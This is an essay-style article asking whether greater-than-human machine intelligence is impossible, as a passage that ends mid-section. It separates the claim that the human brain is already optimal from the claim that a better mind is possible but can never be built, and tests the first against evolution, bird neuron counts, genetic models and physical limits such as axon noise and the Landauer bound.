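# Is greater-than-human machine intelligence impossible? The optimal-brain claim and the unreachable-technology claim

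## Two claims behind "the singularity is impossible"

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the phrase this meaning in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the event within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

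Critics of the singularity have disputed its date, its speed and sometimes the whole idea. Those who call it impossible may mean that no mind could surpass the human mind, because the brain is already as good as a mind can get. Or they may mean that a better mind could exist, but science will never find a way to make one. An argument for one of these claims usually doesn't support the other.

### What the word covers

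The idea is older than Vinge's name for it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". An explosion might or might not follow once such a machine exists.

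John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches. But later in the same paper he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence. Superhumanity is the better definition because it leaves open whether a runaway would follow.

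The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" in a broader sense. Boyden (2009), in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*, describes this sense as a period of technological change so rapid that nobody can envision the society beyond it. Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come in 2045. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the astrophysicist Adam Becker describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological progress grows exponentially and makes the singularity inevitable. A reader can reject this law because most technologies eventually level off, and still have no opinion on whether a superhuman mind is possible. The broad sense is still in use. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described "one crazy exponential" without a single tipping point, which is closer to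 Kurzweil's sense than to Vinge's.

A runaway could also happen without any gain in intelligence beyond the human level. In a 2016 essay, the philosopher David Chalmers quotes a version of this idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs of human ability running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite bound if nothing physical intervened. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of the intelligence explosion.

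"Greater intelligence" also needs a definition. If it meant only beating people at something, a basic calculator would already have it, as AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* observes. The relevant kind of intelligence is general. A lecture from the University of Notre Dame defines general artificial intelligence as the capacity to do all or almost all of what an ordinary adult can do. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence), a machine with roughly human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superhuman general intelligence is ability above that of the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else has neither AGI nor superhuman general intelligence. Good's definition is stricter still, since it requires a machine to surpass people *far*, and in *all* their intellectual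 activities.

### The two premises

Anyone who thinks a singularity possible relies on two premises.

> **A.** Some physically possible system has greater general intelligence than any human.
>
> **B.** People could eventually build such a system.

"Human being" in premise A must mean unenhanced humans as they have been so far. Otherwise, a genetically enhanced genius would count as human and raise the level of intelligence needed to be greater than human.

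The optimal-brain claim is that greater-than-human machine intelligence is impossible. The unreachable-technology claim is that it is possible but people will never be able to build it. The two claims cannot both be true, because the second grants the possibility that the first denies. Either one implies that people will never build such a machine, since people cannot build what is impossible. A sceptic who says only that building it will never be feasible has therefore not chosen between them.

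Supporting the optimal-brain claim requires showing that general intelligence has a limit that applies to every physically possible system, and that human brains have reached it. The evidence would come from physics, the theory of computation and neuroscience. A single counterexample would refute the claim, even if it existed only as a sound design. Supporting the unreachable-technology claim requires showing that some obstacle in the search for greater-than-human machine intelligence, perhaps the limits of human ingenuity or the rising cost of research, permanently blocks every route. The history and economics of science are relevant to that question, but facts such as a neuron's energy budget mostly aren't.

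Refuting one claim therefore does little to refute the other. Chalmers and others have tried to establish A by pointing to the brain as a working example of a physical mind. If A were established, the optimal-brain claim would be false, but greater-than-human machine intelligence could still remain out of reach forever. If instead every argument for an obstacle in research failed, the optimal-brain claim could still be true, because even scientists with unlimited time and money cannot find a better mind if none is possible. Only a positive demonstration of B would refute both claims, and the plainest demonstration would be a finished system.

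Vinge did not separate the premises when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". If "can" means only that physics permits it, he infers something stronger than B from A. He supports this inference by arguing that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that somebody will pursue it. That competition explains why people would keep trying, but not why they would succeed.

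Vinge did describe how they might fail. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants agreed with an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to continue it. This is a small version of the unreachable-technology claim, since engineers stall before they match the brain, but nothing in the argument makes the brain an upper limit on intelligence.

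### How impossible?

A claim that something is impossible can be stronger or weaker. A largest whole number is logically impossible, because the description contradicts itself. A perpetual-motion machine is physically impossible, because it would break the laws of nature. Restoring a burnt letter from its ash and smoke would break no known law of nature, but nobody will ever do it.

The optimal-brain claim treats greater-than-human machine intelligence as impossible in the same way as a perpetual-motion machine, or as a largest number if the supposed ceiling turns out to be mathematical. In the unreachable-technology claim, the impossibility is of the same kind as in the burnt-letter example. This claim is unusually strong for its kind because it covers whatever tools and institutions science may have in a thousand years, as well as those it has now. "Could" in premise B is equally broad.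 It has no time limit and means that people would be able to build such a machine, whether or not they would choose to.

One objection fits neither claim. It holds that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy includes it in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), his survey of arguments from people who are unworried by advanced AI. If the objection is right, premise A is meaningless rather than false. The optimal-brain claim would be meaningless too, because "nothing could be smarter than a human" makes the same comparison. A sceptic can therefore use this objection or the optimal-brain claim, but not both. The definition of superhuman general intelligence weakens the objection somewhat, because a system that outdid the best humans at nearly every intellectual task would be ahead on almost any way of weighing the dimensions.

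### Machines are only one route

Vinge listed four ways to a singularity. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. People might use computer interfaces so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. And biologists might improve the natural human intellect. He thought building on human minds was probably much easier than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

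So an argument against thinking machines is not enough to rule out the singularity. A proof that no digital computer can have a mind would rule out the first route but not the biological one, because a person with altered genes is not a digital computer. The optimal-brain claim would rule out every route, because if no possible system can do better than the brain, neither chip design nor gene editing can produce one that does. A defender of the unreachable-technology claim has to rule out each route separately or find an obstacle common to them all.

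Not everyone would count all four. Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic, who wrote a series on the singularity for GOOD magazine in 2009 and 2010, count only thinkers with a fundamentally improved cognitive architecture. *Building the Everything Machine* excludes organisations and countries, arguing that a tribe of chimpanzees is not a smarter-than-chimpanzee intelligence. Vinge's network with its users is hard to reconcile with that rule. But without the rule the question would be trivial, because a university could count as one mind and greater-than-human intelligence would have existed for centuries.

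Speed raises a similar difficulty for the optimal-brain claim. Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a difference in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never produce any human insight. But a human mind running a million times faster, a figure he uses elsewhere in the paper, would fit forty years of thought into about twenty-one minutes. A defender of the claim must argue either that no system could think much faster than a brain or that speed does not count. The second position is easier to defend, but it concedes most of what people hoped or feared from a singularity.

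### Two objections from GOOD magazine

Anissimov devoted the seventh part of the series to critics. He was then media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which studied how to make a singularity go well. *Criticisms of the Singularity*, by Anissimov and Mijic, divides objections into those about feasibility and those about desirability. The two most common feasibility objections correspond roughly to the optimal-brain claim and the unreachable-technology claim.

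Anissimov calls one of them the "Imago Dei" objection, after the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. The reasoning is that if a superior being were possible, God would have created us that way. This amounts to denying premise A on theological grounds. Anissimov replies that science, experimental psychology and common sense all reveal intellectual shortcomings in humans, and that some people have more of them than others.

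The reply works against the claim that the human mind is perfect. It is weaker against the claim that the mind is optimal, because the best possible design may still have faults if removing any of them would introduce a worse one. Differences between people show that most brains fall short of what a brain can do. Showing that even the best brains fall short of what any system can do takes further evidence about why the shortcomings exist and whether another design could avoid them.

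The other is the "Microsoft Windows" objection, that no one can expect superintelligent robots in this century when programmers cannot even produce a decent operating system. Taken literally, this covers only the present century, so someone could raise it and still expect success in the next. It becomes the unreachable-technology claim only if one drops the date and adds a reason why programmers will never improve.

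Anissimov answers that the problem with operating systems is that a huge number of programmers work on them with no coherent theory to agree on. In optics and aerospace, large teams cooperate well because tested theories fix many of the product's parameters. He writes that artificial intelligence could reach the human level and go beyond it if it one day had such an organising theory, and he concedes that none existed at the time. This defence of premise B is only conditional, and a critic could reply that the theory may never come. Anissimov may also concede more than he needs to. Engineers ran steam engines for generations before anyone had a theory of heat that explained them, so a missing theory is weak evidence that a machine cannot be built.

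### Claims that only sound like impossibility

Many claims described as "the singularity is impossible" are weaker than that. Yampolskiy's survey lists several separately, with "too far" and "no obvious path" from current AI among objections about priorities, and "superintelligence is impossible", "self-improvement is impossible" and "AI can't be conscious" as three distinct technical objections. But Yampolskiy explains the first of these three as the belief that superintelligence can never be built, which covers both the optimal-brain claim and the unreachable-technology claim. He adds that most people in this camp give superintelligence a very small but usually nonzero probability, so strictly most of them think it improbable rather than impossible.

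Both premises are compatible with forecasting that the singularity is not near, with judging that present methods will not produce it, and with denying runaway growth. If machines passed the best humans, improved slowly for a century and then levelled off, Vinge's singularity would have happened without Good's explosion. The two are easy to confuse because many writers call the explosion "the singularity". The Notre Dame lecture uses the word this way when it takes up first whether there will be AI and then, if so, whether there will be a singularity. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against explosive growth, so his case applies to Good's explosion and not to Vinge's singularity.

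Consciousness is also a separate matter. Premise A is about what a system can do, so a machine with no inner experience would satisfy it by outperforming the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Someone might reply that some of those tasks require consciousness, but that is a further claim about the tasks and would need its own argument.

Finally, people might never build a superhuman intelligence even if they could. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) opens with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about civilisations that discover the immense powers of science. Some place limits on what they may do and survive, while others perish. Such limits or destruction could prevent a singularity without making premise B false. A ban on superhuman machines even largely presupposes B, because there is no need to ban something impossible. Vinge thought bans futile, because a law against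 such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His argument is about politics, and it could be wrong even if both premises were true.

### Sorting some sceptics

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay that people still cite against the singularity. Their claim is about timing, since they suppose that the singularity "might one day occur" and expect it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' outline of the essay, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, supports this reading, because it gives the conclusion that neither copying a brain nor creating an equivalent from scratch is likely by 2045. One of the reasons, that each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath, could be used to argue that the technology is permanently unreachable, but Allen and Greaves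 do not take it that far.

According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), Erik Larson thinks AGI requires abductive inference, which means reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would explain it. He thinks current ideas in computer science cannot supply this, and that researchers neglect the hard work in favour of practical applications. If he is right, current methods will not lead to AGI, but other methods might, and his complaint about neglect would make little sense if the work were hopeless.

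The journalist Alex Knapp and the AI researcher François Chollet both argue against runaway growth. Discover magazine summarised Knapp's view as saying that even if AI reached or passed the human level, it would not be independent, self-motivated or well-rounded enough to bootstrap its own intelligence. Most of this does not challenge premise A, though "well-rounded" raises a doubt about generality, and a stronger version of that doubt would question whether machines can have superhuman *general* intelligence. Chollet objects to the idea of a "brain in jar" that could become arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that he knows of no major technical voice in the field who holds that idea, and that some systems, including the human brain, do well across a broad variety of environments.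 Neither Knapp's argument nor Chollet's settles whether something could do better than the brain.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, is harder to classify. In his column *In the Year 9595*, Shermer (2012) asks whether Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, knew that it had won and felt flushed with pride, which is a question about consciousness. He ends by predicting that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be", which literally means it will never arrive. But he leads up to that line with an anecdote about a robot swarm that failed because of wireless interference. The anecdote is evidence about robots in 2012, so the line reads best as a joke at the expense of forecasters.

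Yampolskiy quotes other critics of the singularity who come closer to a flat denial. They hold that only someone unable to understand human intelligence could imagine a computer with greater imagination, wisdom or intuition than people have. This is a categorical claim of impossibility, but it covers only computers and leaves out Vinge's biological route. Even if it is true, the brain might be far from optimal.

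The software tester James Bach raises a doubt that could be developed into the unreachable-technology claim. On his site, Satisfice, he lists human overconfidence in human designs among the things that have stayed more or less constant for 10,000 years. When a reader told him that the unaugmented human mind would one day look like outdated software, Bach replied "Maybe", and added that a testing problem would remain. He thus partly grants premise A, while his point about testing could be used to question B. But people may manage to build a machine that they cannot test properly, so the testing problem alone does not show that the technology is unreachable.

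None of these writers asserts the optimal-brain claim. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* comes closest when it asks whether the laws of thermodynamics limit neuron-based intelligence, in birds and porpoises as well as primates. The scientists interviewed for the article generally thought the question worth contemplating. If they do, the limit applies to every brain made of neurons. The optimal-brain claim further requires that human brains have already reached that limit and that nothing made of any other material could exceed it.

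## What it would mean for the human brain to be optimal

A design is optimal if it is the best by some measure among some set of alternatives, so anyone who calls the human brain optimal has to say which measure and which alternatives. The optimal-brain claim is that no physically possible system, whatever resources it uses, could have greater general intelligence than the human brain.

People who admire the brain's design usually mean something narrower. The brain could be:

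- the best among nearby variants, so that any small change would make it worse
- the best under biological limits, meaning the best that living cells can form inside a body that has to be born and fed
- the best per joule, doing the most thinking with each unit of energy
- the best per unit of data, learning the most from a given amount of experience
- the highest in ability of any possible system, at any size or cost

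Only the last of these would make greater intelligence impossible. A brain that is better than all its nearby variants may still be worse than a very different design. The brain could also be the most efficient design without being the most intelligent. If the brain scores 10 on some scale of intelligence using 20 watts, and a machine scores 15 using 20 million watts, the machine is more intelligent despite being far less efficient.

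The brain also needs far less data than a language model. A child learns to talk from perhaps a hundred million words at most, while developers train language models on trillions. But a machine that needs ten thousand times as much text can still become more capable than a person, provided that much text exists.

### The best design under limits

A constrained optimum is the best design available under given limits. Let D be the set of all physically possible systems, let C be the smaller set of those that respect the limits of biology, and let f be general intelligence. Every member of C is also a member of D, so

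> the maximum of f over C ≤ the maximum of f over D.

The best possible mind is at least as good as the best biological brain, and may be better. A defender of the optimal-brain claim has to show that removing the brain's biological limits would bring no improvement. Evidence that the brain performs well within those limits can't show this, and may even suggest the opposite. If the brain's design is already as good as its limits on space and energy allow, its remaining weaknesses come either from those limits or from the nature of thinking, and engineers can give a machine more space and energy.

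Flight is the usual illustration. A wandering albatross weighs around ten kilograms and crosses oceans with hardly a wingbeat, and engineers would struggle to build a better ten-kilogram flyer fuelled by fish. A biologist in 1900 could have argued that muscle, bone and feathers will never lift a hundred tonnes, and would have been right. A loaded Boeing 747 takes off at about 400 tonnes and cruises at about 900 kilometres per hour. It also burns fuel at a rate of roughly 100 megawatts, needs a runway and cannot reproduce, so it is a poor design by the albatross's standards. Its designers could make it so heavy because they did not have to use muscle or grow the aircraft from an egg.

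The comparison with flight shows that "nothing alive does this better" is a bad reason to conclude that nothing could. It doesn't prove that minds are like flight. More power plainly produces more lift, but someone could hold that beyond a certain point, extra size and speed add no intelligence.

### What engineers can leave out

The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* lists ways a machine could escape the brain's limits. The table's figures for signal speed and sequential steps come from that list, but its entries for power, construction and copying do not.

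| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 1.3 litres, in a head that once had to fit through a birth canal | A building or larger |
| Power | About 20 watts | 100 megawatts in a large data centre, or five million times as much |
| Signal speed | 75 metres per second or slower along axons, the fibres that connect neurons | Up to the speed of light, about four million times as fast |
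| Steps in sequence | About 100 in any rapid computation | Billions per second |
| Construction | Grows from one cell and has to work at every stage of growth | Engineers assemble finished parts and test them first |
| Copying | None, so every child starts learning afresh | Minutes for a trained network |

The time a signal takes to cross a brain or a machine depends on both the distance and the signal's speed. At 75 metres per second, a signal crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in about two milliseconds. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time. Signals in real cables travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, but a machine the size of a city could still have shorter internal delays than a brain.

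Neurons need several milliseconds each to respond, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row. The brain must do the rest of the work in parallel, which suits vision well but poorly suits problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Software can also be copied quickly. A network with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second link can send in under 15 minutes, while a surgeon needs a decade or more to pass on comparable skill. But copying produces more minds without improving any of them. Someone who doesn't count a university as a single intelligence may not count a thousand copies of a program as one either, so copying supports premise A less strongly than speed or size does.

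*Plenty of Room Above Us* also includes rationality, on the ground that engineers can build machines around approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning. That argument is weaker now, because developers mostly train large networks on data, and the resulting systems have biases of their own. The differences in the table, by contrast, don't depend on how AI is built. None of them makes a machine intelligent, but they are reasons to think that the brain's limits don't apply to all systems.

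### The argument from evolution

A defender of the brain might answer that natural selection had a very long time to work on the problem. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Greater intelligence helped human ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Selection for intelligence went on long enough to produce the best brain possible.
3. So if a better brain were possible, people would already have it.

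Natural selection could only work with living tissue, so even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that the human brain is the best possible under biological limits. There are also good reasons to doubt that conclusion.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, examine the argument as it applies to drugs and genetic changes that might enhance people. For any supposed improvement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it, a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They think an enhancement probably has a hidden drawback if nobody can answer this question for it, but that the question often has an answer.

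Some of the trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. (An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses just under 100 watts, so the brain uses about 20.) For people who were often short of food, a brain that used more energy might have done more harm than good, and a bigger head made birth more dangerous. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. Bostrom and Sandberg also cite a modest correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive capacity in humans, which suggests that limits on head size made our ancestors somewhat less intelligent than they would otherwise have been.

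Natural selection favors traits that help leave descendants, and these are sometimes different from the traits people now want. It increases intelligence only as far as intelligence helps with reproduction. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, so nothing in their lives directly rewarded a talent for calculus. This undermines the argument more than the changes in diet do. Even perfect selection would have produced the brain best for reproduction on the African savannah, and there is no reason to expect that brain to also be the most intelligent.

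Evolution also can't reach some designs. Organisms build with proteins in water, which is why no animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips. Other designs are out of reach because the intermediate stages are worse than the starting point. The human appendix can become fatally infected, and people might be better off without one, but a slightly smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so selection can't get rid of it gradually.

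Evolution also had limited time to optimise the brain. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s needs about ln(9,999)/s, or 9.2/s, generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, that is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years each. Bostrom and Sandberg take the ancestral human environment to have lasted at least 200,000 years, so a mutation with that advantage might not have finished spreading.

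They also warn that evolution's inability to use a particular means does not explain why it missed a result it could have reached another way. Evolution could not make chips, but it could have added neurons, so someone who expects a machine to gain intelligence from sheer size should explain why human brains did not grow larger. A plausible explanation is that larger brains need more food and make childbirth harder, and neither limit applies to a computer.

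The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig are more pessimistic about enhancement. In *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their work, they compare intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. Hills and Hertwig point out that drugs for attention often help people with poor attention but do little for people whose attention is already good, or even make it worse. They also cite the Russian mnemonist Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless but who had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. They think evolutionary theory makes it extremely unlikely that an enhanced mind would be better at everything, but they also deny that the human mind is optimally designed or beyond improvement.

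These are mostly examples of a brain that is best among nearby variants. If a little more focus makes someone worse at a task, their level of focus is near the best level for the rest of their brain. A design with a different memory system or more energy might have a different best level of focus, and might perform the task better at that level.

Some of the trade-offs, however, come from the task itself, so a machine would face them too, but it could still perform better than a person. Hills and Hertwig use the example of deciding when to give up on one goal and turn to the next. Suppose that working on a goal for t seconds earns F(t), with diminishing returns, and that switching takes T seconds. The average rate of return is F(t)/(t + T). With F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T = 5, the best moment to switch comes after about 2.9 seconds, and the rate is then about 0.10 per second. Switching earlier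 or later gives a lower rate. A machine that did everything ten times as fast would also lose by focusing too long, but its best moment to switch would come at 0.29 seconds, with a rate of about 1.0 per second.

In Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*, a blogger who had just compared mind uploading to a cargo cult said Hills and Hertwig's paper addressed, in a sense, a similar question. The paper is relevant to Vinge's biological route to the singularity, at least where that route relies on drugs, but it contains very little about machines.

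### Denser brains in birds

Comparison with other animals gives a more direct test of whether human brains are the best that biology can do. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 species of bird. They ground the tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples, and used a marker for neurons to find what share came from neurons. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw's walnut-sized brain has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque's lemon-sized brain.

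Suzana Herculano-Houzel, one of the senior researchers on the study, explained that birds manage this by keeping most of their neurons small and locally connected, with only a small percentage growing long. Neuroanatomists had believed that neurons must get bigger as brains do, because they have to connect over longer distances. *Bird brains* suggests that birds may have evolved this alternative because flight limits their weight, although Herculano-Houzel left open the possibility that small neurons are the older arrangement and mammals departed from it.

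Researchers scanned ten pigeons to measure how much glucose their brains consumed, and calculated that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much energy as a mammal's, according to Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*. Energy use per neuron had seemed roughly fixed, because *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Pigeon neurons are smaller, which explains part of the difference, but the pigeon researchers think that other, unknown mechanisms must contribute, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022).

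So human neurons are neither the smallest that evolution has produced nor the ones that use the least energy. This doesn't show that birds have the better design, because a small neuron may do less than a large one, and Herculano-Houzel acknowledged that the link between neuron count and intelligence is not firmly established. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* raises the possibility that birds need more neurons for the same computation, because they lack the pyramidal cells whose long fibres connect distant regions in mammals. But crows and parrots with brains of 10 to 20 grams show cognitive abilities comparable to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams, so bird brains can do a lot for their weight even if their individual neurons do less.

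A larger study, *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022), also narrows the gap between birds and primates. It combined neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. In its best-fitting model, monkeys and apes have the same relationship between brain mass and neuron number as the group of birds that includes parrots, songbirds, hawks and owls. Most other mammals have lower neuron density. Density also falls as brains get larger, so a bird's brain scaled up to human size might not keep its advantage.

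Kverková and colleagues found only four major shifts in the scaling of neuron numbers in more than 300 million years, and they infer that strong constraints are at work. The rarity of these shifts is no reason to think that today's brains are the best possible. The shifts that did occur brought large increases, and the changes leading to mammals and to birds happened independently. That pattern fits a process that stays near one solution for a very long time and occasionally reaches a better one.

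### How far could human genes go?

The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that even ordinary human DNA could produce a person far more intelligent than anyone who has lived. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Hsu (2014) assumes that a very large number of genetic variants each affect intelligence by a small amount, and that their effects add up. There is some evidence that the effects add up, because people's test scores become more alike roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Scores correlate at 0.82 for identical twins raised together and at 0.47 for ordinary siblings, who share about half of the genes that vary.

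To see what follows, take N places in the genome where a person has either a helpful variant or a harmful one, all with effects of the same size. Leave the environment out of it. If each harmful variant occurs with frequency p, independently of the others, then:

- the average person has pN harmful variants
- the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that average, is √(Np(1 − p)) variants
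- the best possible genome has no harmful variants, so it is pN variants better than average

Dividing the last quantity by the spread gives the distance from the average to the maximum, in standard deviations:

> pN / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np/(1 − p)).

If the two variants are equally common, p is ½ and the distance is √N. With N = 10,000, the best genome is 100 standard deviations above the mean. Hsu gives this figure and says he is ignoring the frequencies for simplicity. In a Nautilus article, he converted it to more than 1,000 IQ points but cautioned that IQ may have no meaning in that range.

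In Hsu's data, harmful variants appear to be the rarer ones, with p between about 0.1 and 0.2. The formula then gives 33 to 50 standard deviations instead of 100. The estimate of N is rough. Hsu's team estimated that about 40 genetic differences go with one standard deviation in ability, but their sample was small enough to leave statistical noise of 50 to 100. He treats 10,000 for N as closer to an upper bound than a measurement.

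With p = 0.1, the probability that someone has none of the 10,000 harmful variants is 0.9^10,000, or about 1 in 10^458. Only around 100 billion people have ever lived, so no such person would have been born by chance, and their absence from history is no evidence that such a person is impossible.

The weak point is additivity, the assumption that the variants' effects simply add up. It describes differences between existing people. In this model with p = 0.1, nearly all of them have between about 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and nobody has observed a person with 50. Hsu explains that the effects would look additive even if genes interact strongly, because few people have both of any two rare variants, so the interaction hardly shows up in the statistics. The statistics therefore can't rule out interactions that would matter in an extreme genome. For example, several variants might all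 raise the level of one protein, and the benefit might stop once there is enough of it.

A small amount of curvature would be hard to detect but would have large effects far from the mean. Suppose a genome that the additive model places x standard deviations above the mean really yields 20(1 − e^(−x/20)) standard deviations. At x = 3 this gives 2.8, which is close to the additive prediction, but at x = 33 it gives only 16.

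*Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) discusses another objection, raised by the biologist PZ Myers. Myers took Hsu's 10,000 to be a number of genes, about half of the human genome, and asked what else those genes do. Hsu was counting variants, and one gene can have many, so the figure of half the genome is wrong. The question is still a good one, because a genome that maximised intelligence might damage the heart or the immune system, or require a head too large to be born.

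Breeding experiments show how far a trait can move before such problems stop it. After more than 100 generations of selection in maize, the difference in oil content between the high and low strains was about 32 times the original standard deviation, and it was still growing. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day. Farm hens are probably close to a ceiling now, since an egg takes about a day to form, but their wild ancestors were far below it. Neither trait is as complicated as intelligence, and breeders can accept side effects that nobody would accept in a child.

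But the optimal-brain claim is false even if Hsu's maximum is far too high. If ability follows a normal distribution, the most able of 100 billion people would be expected to stand about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. With p = 0.1, that level corresponds to roughly 800 harmful variants, or about 755 on the curved version of the model, compared with 1,000 in the average person. Additivity therefore has to hold only a little beyond the range geneticists can observe to produce someone more intelligent than any human so far. The claim could be true only if the gains stopped almost exactly at the level the most able person in history happened to reach.

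## Are neurons close to the limits of physics?

Another argument that the brain is close to optimal comes from physics. Neurons need energy, space and time to send signals, and if they already use all three about as well as the laws of nature allow, there may be little room for anything better. In *The Physical Limits to Genius*, which Scientific American also published as *The Limits of Intelligence*, the science journalist Douglas Fox applies this argument to animals. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument that also covers computers.

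### Wires and noise

Adding neurons is the obvious way to improve a brain, but in most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons. These sit further apart and need longer axons, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its pulses by only about 40 per cent.

On those figures, speed grows roughly as the square root of width. If a brain doubles in length, breadth and height, signals must travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so each long axon must be four times as wide. It is also twice as long, so it uses eight times the energy and fills 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times the space, in a brain with only eight times the volume. In larger real brains, axons thicken less than this. Signals slow down, a smaller share of neurons have long-distance connections, and wiring still takes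 up more of the brain. Fox sees no sign that cows are smarter than mice, although a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's.

Primates avoid some of this because most of their cortical neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one, about 86 billion, would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4.

Neurons can't shrink indefinitely. Their pulses depend on ion channels, proteins that open and close pores in the cell membrane and are so small that heat alone can open or close them. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening hardly matters, but in a thin axon it can set off a pulse. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably fire about six accidental pulses per second, and slightly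 thinner ones would fire more than 100. Stiffer channels would open or close by accident less often but take more energy to operate.

This is good evidence that cortical axons can't get much thinner. It is weaker evidence that the human brain as a whole has reached a limit, since a brain with more food and more room could have more neurons. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could evolve as many neurons as we have only because cooking let them get more calories from the same food. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

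A machine doesn't need ion channels. Transistors have noise problems too, because when their features are smaller than about 10 nanometres, a single stray atom can change how a transistor behaves. But Fox points out that engineers might get round this with a new technology, whereas life has to work within a framework that has evolved over 600 million years.

### Twenty watts and the Landauer limit

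A limit on machines as well as brains would have to come from something more general than the chemistry of cells. The usual candidate is the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. A stored bit may be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. The smallest amount of heat that will do is

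> E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Twenty watts would pay for roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

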